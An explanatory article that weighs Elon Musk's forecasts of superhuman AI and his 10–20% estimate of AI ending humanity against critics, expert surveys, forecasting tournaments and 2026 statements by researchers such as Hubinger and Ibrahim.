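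On 31 August he wrote on X that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. This excludes physical work, as Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* (2026) explained. Three weeks later he promised that AI would "beat all fields", without excluding physical work.

### The sceptics of 2024

Grady Booch, a software engineer and frequent critic of AI hype, responded to the April 2024 forecast by pointing to Musk's record, above all his repeated promises of self-driving cars. RTTNews' *Musk Predicts AI Will Outsmart Humans By 2026* mentioned the criticism. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, added that Musk had originally promised flights to Mars by 2024 and that Tesla's Cybertruck came out more than two years late. Morris noted that Musk's forecasts were especially likely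 to be premature when he had a product to sell, as he did with Grok.

Booch's objection held up well for the end-2025 date, but it is about Musk's forecasting and offers little evidence about AI. Some of the things Musk predicted, such as the Cybertruck, did arrive late, so his record is a better reason to add a few years to his dates than to dismiss them.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, offered to bet Musk a million dollars that the 2024 forecast was wrong. Musk never replied. The even odds he gave at the summit would have given him no financial reason to accept an even-money bet, but if he believed the "probably" in his post, he should have expected to win.

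Marcus would have won the bet. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), he offered the same bet against Musk's new forecast for 2027, again without an answer, and accused Musk of quietly moving the date back. He argued that machines still made things up and could not write prize-worthy novels, and said AI had solved "approximately zero" of ten challenges he had set at the end of 2024.

That count soon looked too harsh. One of the ten was to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Less than three months after Marcus's post, Claude and Alpöge had done this for their own proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus had asked for a system that could do it with arbitrary proofs, so one success does not complete the challenge, but it is substantial progress. He was right about 2025, but that only modestly supports his doubts about 2027.

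### Other forecasts in late 2026

Musk's dates no longer stand out as they did in 2024. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, said early that year that AGI could arrive by 2030. In October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal, he expected it within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. His estimate has become a little earlier and Musk's has become later, so the two are now close. Hassabis also sets a demanding standard for AGI, the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he proposes is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did a few years later.

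In November 2026, Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" would exist before 2028, Digg reported. He uses the term for AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. That is a much lower bar than outdoing the smartest people, so his estimate supports Musk's dates less than it seems to.

The closest match comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027". Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that November said AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That is roughly what Musk told the March summit. The update gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Musk had said AI *will* surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028 "at the latest". He gave no probability for this, though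 he had given one at the 2024 summit.

### Smarter than everyone combined

The 2029–2030 forecast is still open, and it may be hard to settle even when the date comes. In the Tangen interview, Musk suggested comparing the total computing power of AI with that of all human brains, but the livestream dropped out before he gave any numbers for the comparison. The growth rates he gave there, from tenfold a year to tenfold every nine months, would multiply AI computing power by between 100,000 and nearly five million in five years. At the rate Epoch measured for new chips, the increase over the same period would be about a hundredfold.

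On that test, AI is far behind the schedule he described. But the hardware count may be a poor guide, because better training methods can make a system more capable on the same chips.

He also gave Tangen a harder standard, AI smarter than all humans working together with the help of computers. By 2030 those computers will be running AI, so every improvement in AI that people can use will also raise the standard. Musk's latest estimate for when AI will pass the easier standard, the sum of human intelligence, is about 2031, later than the range he gave at the summit.

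## How the press, researchers and forecasters responded

### How the remark travelled

Diamandis released the whole conversation as a podcast on 25 March 2024, according to Metacast's *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink* (2024). The extinction estimate spread more widely after he posted a short clip on X three days later. Benzinga (2024) reported on the clip that weekend. Business Insider ran a story at about the same time and asked Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, to respond. Much of the later coverage repeated Business Insider's story.

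Musk put the risk at "about 10% or 20% or something like that". Business Insider used the top of that range in its headline, which gave a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity and summed up his view as "we should do it anyway". A headline saying 10% would have been just as accurate. The paraphrase fits Musk's work in AI, but he had said only that the probable good scenario outweighed the bad one.

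Other outlets introduced errors as they copied the story. VCPost's *Elon Musk Claims AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2024) reported that Hinton agreed with Musk, when Musk had said he agreed with Hinton. The reversal made a number Musk had borrowed look like one that a leading scientist had endorsed. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* put Musk in the "Great AI Debate", a different session, and in April still dated the summit to "earlier this month".

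Some outlets led with Yampolskiy's much higher figure instead. Windows Central's *AI safety researcher warns there's a 99.999999% probability AI will end humanity* said Musk wanted to press on "despite inevitable doom", although Musk's own estimate was at most 20%. IBTimes UK's *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care* presented Musk as indifferent to a 99% risk, which was not his estimate. In Pakistan, The News International wrote that Yampolskiy had backed Musk's claim, but also quoted Yampolskiy disagreeing with it.

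### Whether Musk had backtracked

Benzinga wrote that Musk had apparently had a surprising change of mind about superintelligence. His earlier statements only partly support this. In 2014 he told an MIT symposium that with AI "we are summoning the demon" and called it the biggest existential threat. In November 2023 he said the risk was "not zero". The 10–20% estimate is consistent with both remarks.

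Musk's view of what to do about the danger had changed by July 2023, when he launched xAI less than four months after signing the pause letter. Benzinga noted the change about eight months later.

### Yampolskiy and LeCun

Yampolskiy, who directs the Cyber Security Laboratory at the University of Louisville, told Business Insider that Musk's estimate was "a bit too conservative" and put his own at 99.999999%. He also rejected the idea of building AI to beat less careful rivals, because "uncontrolled superintelligence is equally bad, no matter who makes it". He wanted developers to abandon the technology.

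His figure gives humanity one chance in 100 million of surviving. He must be assuming that somebody builds superintelligence, since otherwise his advice to stop would be pointless. Even then, he has to be almost perfectly sure that nobody will ever find a way to control such a system and that an uncontrolled one would destroy everyone. Careful arguments about new technology are wrong far more often than once in 100 million times. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gives his estimate as 99.99%, which would make survival 10,000 times as likely, so the decimals are better read as emphasis than as measurement.

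Yampolskiy's argument about the race doesn't depend on such an extreme number. If the risk were 20% no matter who built superintelligence, Musk wouldn't reduce it by building it first, and speeding up the race would bring the danger closer. The argument does depend on the risk being about the same for every builder. That holds if control is impossible, but not if it is only difficult, because a careful company might then succeed where a careless one failed. Developers' choices clearly affect how today's chatbots behave, as Grok's record shows. Yampolskiy has to show that those differences stop mattering once AI is far more capable than people.

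Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, thinks control is an ordinary engineering problem, and has compared it with making jet engines reliable. He argues that evolution gave some social animals a desire to dominate, and that intelligence does not bring that desire with it. But engineers learnt a great deal from jet engines that failed, and Yampolskiy worries that the first failure of a superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it.

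In 2024 TechRadar reported LeCun's estimate as under 0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping people out. The comparison is a much stronger claim than the number, because an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives about once in 100 million years, or roughly a one-in-a-million chance per century. By 2026 LeCun had left Meta and founded AMI Labs, and Scribner reports him saying that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This comparison is looser, and could be true even if the risk were far above 0.01%.

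### Musk's number beside organised forecasts

Interviews with famous people are a poor way to find out what informed people think. Researchers had already asked the question more carefully in two larger studies.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI and other dangers, and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. They explained their estimates and spent months trying to change one another's minds, with money for those who succeeded, but few did. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the median estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100 as 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts'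 estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. At least a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers that look like zero on the tournament's graph, although TechRadar had written that nobody else was close to LeCun's optimism.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, in autumn 2023. All the participants had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The team randomly gave each of them one of three versions of the extinction question. All three versions covered extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which is broader than what Musk described.

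| Who and when | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024 | AI ends humanity, no date given | 10–20% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
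| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |

Musk's range includes all three of the survey's means, but its low end is twice the usual median. The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very large numbers. Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% of the researchers put the risk at 10% or more, so his estimate was unremarkable among people who build AI. His optimism was unremarkable too, since about 68% thought good outcomes of superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction. Musk's estimate looks extreme compared with the superforecasters', at 26 to 53 times their median.

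The last row of the table is a reason for caution about the other survey results. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the team assigned them at random, so the most likely explanation is that the words "human inability to control" brought a frightening scenario to mind.

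Only 15% of the researchers invited to the survey took part. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, cites the risk that people who answer differ from people who don't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. Katja Grace, who led the survey, defended its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The results of a further survey from 2024 were still unpublished at that time.

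Answers seem to depend on who is asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. A survey taken at one time can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people are more likely to read them.

### How the forecasts have aged

Both exercises are now old. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, and its participants badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. On the four about AI's performance on tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International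 Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, and experts 8.6%.

The institute found no evidence in its data that the superforecasters were wrong about extinction too. Across all the subjects, people who did well on short-term questions held no particular view of long-term risk, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Still, anyone who thought extinction unlikely mainly because powerful AI was a long way off now has much less reason to think so.

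The AI researchers also underestimated the pace of progress. In 2023, their combined forecast was that AI would take 27 years to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came after three years. In November 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) still gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

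The Forecasting Research Institute runs that panel, which provides the best recent comparison with Musk. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked panelists how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. "Rapid" means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, which is roughly what Musk expects.

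So experts who accept Musk's picture of the technology reach the bottom of his range, but they were asked about a disaster that nearly 90% of humanity could survive. Their estimate for extinction alone would have to be lower, perhaps much lower. If rapid progress also multiplied the superforecasters' 2022 estimate by five, it would rise to only about 2%.

AI systems give estimates close to Musk's. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the first version of the AI Impacts question that November. Their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. More expensive models gave somewhat higher estimates. Kauk warns that the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations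 mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Their agreement with Musk, like his with Hinton, therefore adds little independent evidence.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton University, think governments should ignore estimates like these. An insurer can predict car accidents by counting past ones, but there are no past cases of AI wiping out a species like ours. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have records of thousands of small impacts, while nobody has a comparable theory of how societies and superintelligent machines would behave. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which *AI as Normal Technology* calls "feelings dressed up as numbers".

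Forecasters usually earn trust through a good track record. The essay argues that a record is little help with very rare events. In its thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Telling with confidence which forecaster is better would take about 100 million predictions under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, two common ways of grading forecasts.

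This is a good reason not to trust anyone's choice between 0.01% and 1%. It has less force against Musk's figure, because a few dozen predictions would expose a forecaster who kept saying 20% about things that happen 1% of the time. But those predictions would be about elections or exam scores, and skill at those may not carry over to predicting the end of the world.

People's answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite research in which different ways of asking changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million. Seeing examples of other very unlikely events made their estimates much lower.

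The case for using probabilities anyway is that governments have to choose a policy on AI, and leaving it alone is one of the choices. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, but without a number that anyone could check. They have also used a number to make a point. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit of about 0.015%. They could fairly answer that an essay can use a rough figure for illustration, while a government needs a better reason to restrict people's freedom.

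Words leave even more room for misunderstanding. One person's "negligible" may be one in a million and another's one in 50, and they could argue without noticing the difference. Numbers also make it easier to find the reason for a disagreement. In a follow-up to the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Much of the gap came from different ideas about how the world works in general, which an argument about AI alone would not have settled. The 2026 panel was more informative because it asked about slow and rapid AI progress separately, and experts' estimates of the risk differed fivefold between the two.

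A rough probability can guide a decision when every plausible estimate supports the same choice. Spending more on safety research looks sensible whether the risk is 0.38% or 20%. Building superintelligence is harder to judge. In Jones's model, under his more realistic assumptions, a planner who expected only riches from it should accept a risk of up to about 7%, which is well above the superforecasters' estimate but below Musk's.

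Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a middle way. If you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you might guess a one-in-three chance of rolling a star. But you have firm evidence for only one star, and the three unseen sides could hold up to three more, so the chance could be anywhere from one-sixth to four-sixths. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the upper figure Plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

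A p(doom) of 25% could come from someone who has strong evidence both ways and no remaining ignorance, or from someone with 0.1% Belief in catastrophe, 0.3% Belief in safety and no idea about the rest. Musk's 10–20% estimate doesn't show which of these is closer to his position. Asking him for the evidence on each side would have been a better follow-up than any question Diamandis put to him. Assessing each side separately is less useful to a government that has to act, because a range of 0.1% to 99.7% rules out almost nothing.

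### The argument in August and September 2026

Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, refused to give a percentage in August 2026. "It's not zero," she said. "Anything beyond that is just me guessing" (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). She also would not endorse Musk's prediction that money will not matter by 2036. According to Scribner, Hinton told CNN the same month that anyone giving such a probability was "really just making a wild guess", though he still offered 10–20%.

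The dispute reached a much larger audience on 8 September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". His claim is bolder than Musk's at the summit because it has a deadline, and it concerns future systems. Scribner pointed to the *2026 International AI Safety Report*, which found that AI at the time could not cause humanity to lose control.

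Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", drawing on Narayanan and Kapoor. She argued that an expert's reputation was being used in place of data, and that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as deepfake fraud. She is right that Hubinger had no calculation to show. But his job gives him a close view of how well attempts to control AI are going, so his opinion deserves some weight, even if nothing he has seen could establish that the risk is 10% rather than 3%. Her suggestion that insiders profit from the hype fits Musk, who was raising money for xAI, better than it fits Coxon, who had just given up his job.

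Shendruk's article gives a small example of how these numbers lose their meaning. She took Hubinger's "within the next decade" to mean by 2030, although a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. Scribner noted that people mean different things by "doom", but his list, like most, still put their estimates side by side.

Ibrahim avoids these problems by saying very little. The chance of a giant asteroid this century is not zero either, so her answer is consistent with both LeCun's view and Hubinger's. Her actions suggest that she probably puts the risk above one in a million. In 2023 she signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and she told Fortune that it would be irresponsible not to discuss the risk.
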